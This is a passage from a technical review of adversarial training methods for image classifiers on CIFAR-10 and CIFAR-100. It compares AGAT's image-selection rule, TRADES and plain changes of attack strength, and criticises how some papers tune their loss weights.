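Here *f* is the network's raw outputs, x̃ is the altered image, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is 0.5 if the outputs change by 4 and the image by 8, and 0.3 if they change by 6 and 20. AGAT attacks the images with the highest scores and trains on the others unaltered, weighting the loss on those unaltered images by λ. With 30% of images attacked, it reached 76.75% clean and 37.85% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, better on both than full adversarial training in the same experiment. On CIFAR-100 it gained 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 4.5 points of adversarial accuracy. The theoretical argument for the score relies on the altered image staying close to the original, but cropping or erasing part of a photograph changes it far more than an attack does.

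### Comparison with a plain change of attack strength

A method that improves both clean accuracy and robustness over full adversarial training in one experiment may still fall short of what others have achieved with simpler methods. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different strengths and tested them all under 20-step attacks that change pixels by up to 8 brightness levels.

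| Largest pixel change in training | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 93.09 | 20.50 |
| 2 | 91.11 | 28.68 |
| 4 | 88.51 | 36.57 |
| 8 | 84.07 | 43.10 |

Choosing the attack strength therefore already sets the balance, without a selection rule. TRADES, which sets the balance through a weight in its loss, did worse in the same comparison. One TRADES setting gave 81.92% clean and 41.50% adversarial accuracy, and another gave 91.49% and 3.31%. The table has a row that beats each of them on both accuracies.

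The last row is also higher on both accuracies than every CIFAR-10 result for attacking only some of the images, including AGAT's. Training is a more likely reason for the gap than the different number of attack steps, which probably explains little of it. The ordinary network of Asante and colleagues reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, compared with 95.09% here for a very similar network, so their networks were probably far from fully trained. Selecting images may help only in short training runs. The methods may still be worth using to save time, but none of them has improved on the existing trade-off on CIFAR-10.

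The weight in a training loss is also different from λ in the score. Setting the weight to 0.8 doesn't produce the network with the best score at λ = 0.8, because losses and accuracies are on different scales. To find that network, a user has to train with several loss weights, compare the networks' scores on validation data, and use the test set only for the one that scores best. None of these papers describes tuning its weight this way. Ye and colleagues don't give the value of their weight λ, and Mendonça and colleagues seem to evaluate their sweep over the share of selected images on the same test images as their main results. Full adversarial training has no such weight to tune, so if Ye and colleagues picked λ by test accuracy, part of the margin rule's 2.2-point lead in adversarial accuracy would come from having had more tries.

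The network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* lets the user choose the balance after training, by taking the expected attack strength as an extra input. A small added network, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, uses this input to rescale and shift the main network's internal features. On ResNet-18, the method reached 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% under the strongest attack, but these figures apparently come from two settings, each matched to its test. The same probably applies to the results for a wide network. A user who can't tell which images have been attacked must choose one setting for all of them, and would get the matched accuracy on only one kind of image.
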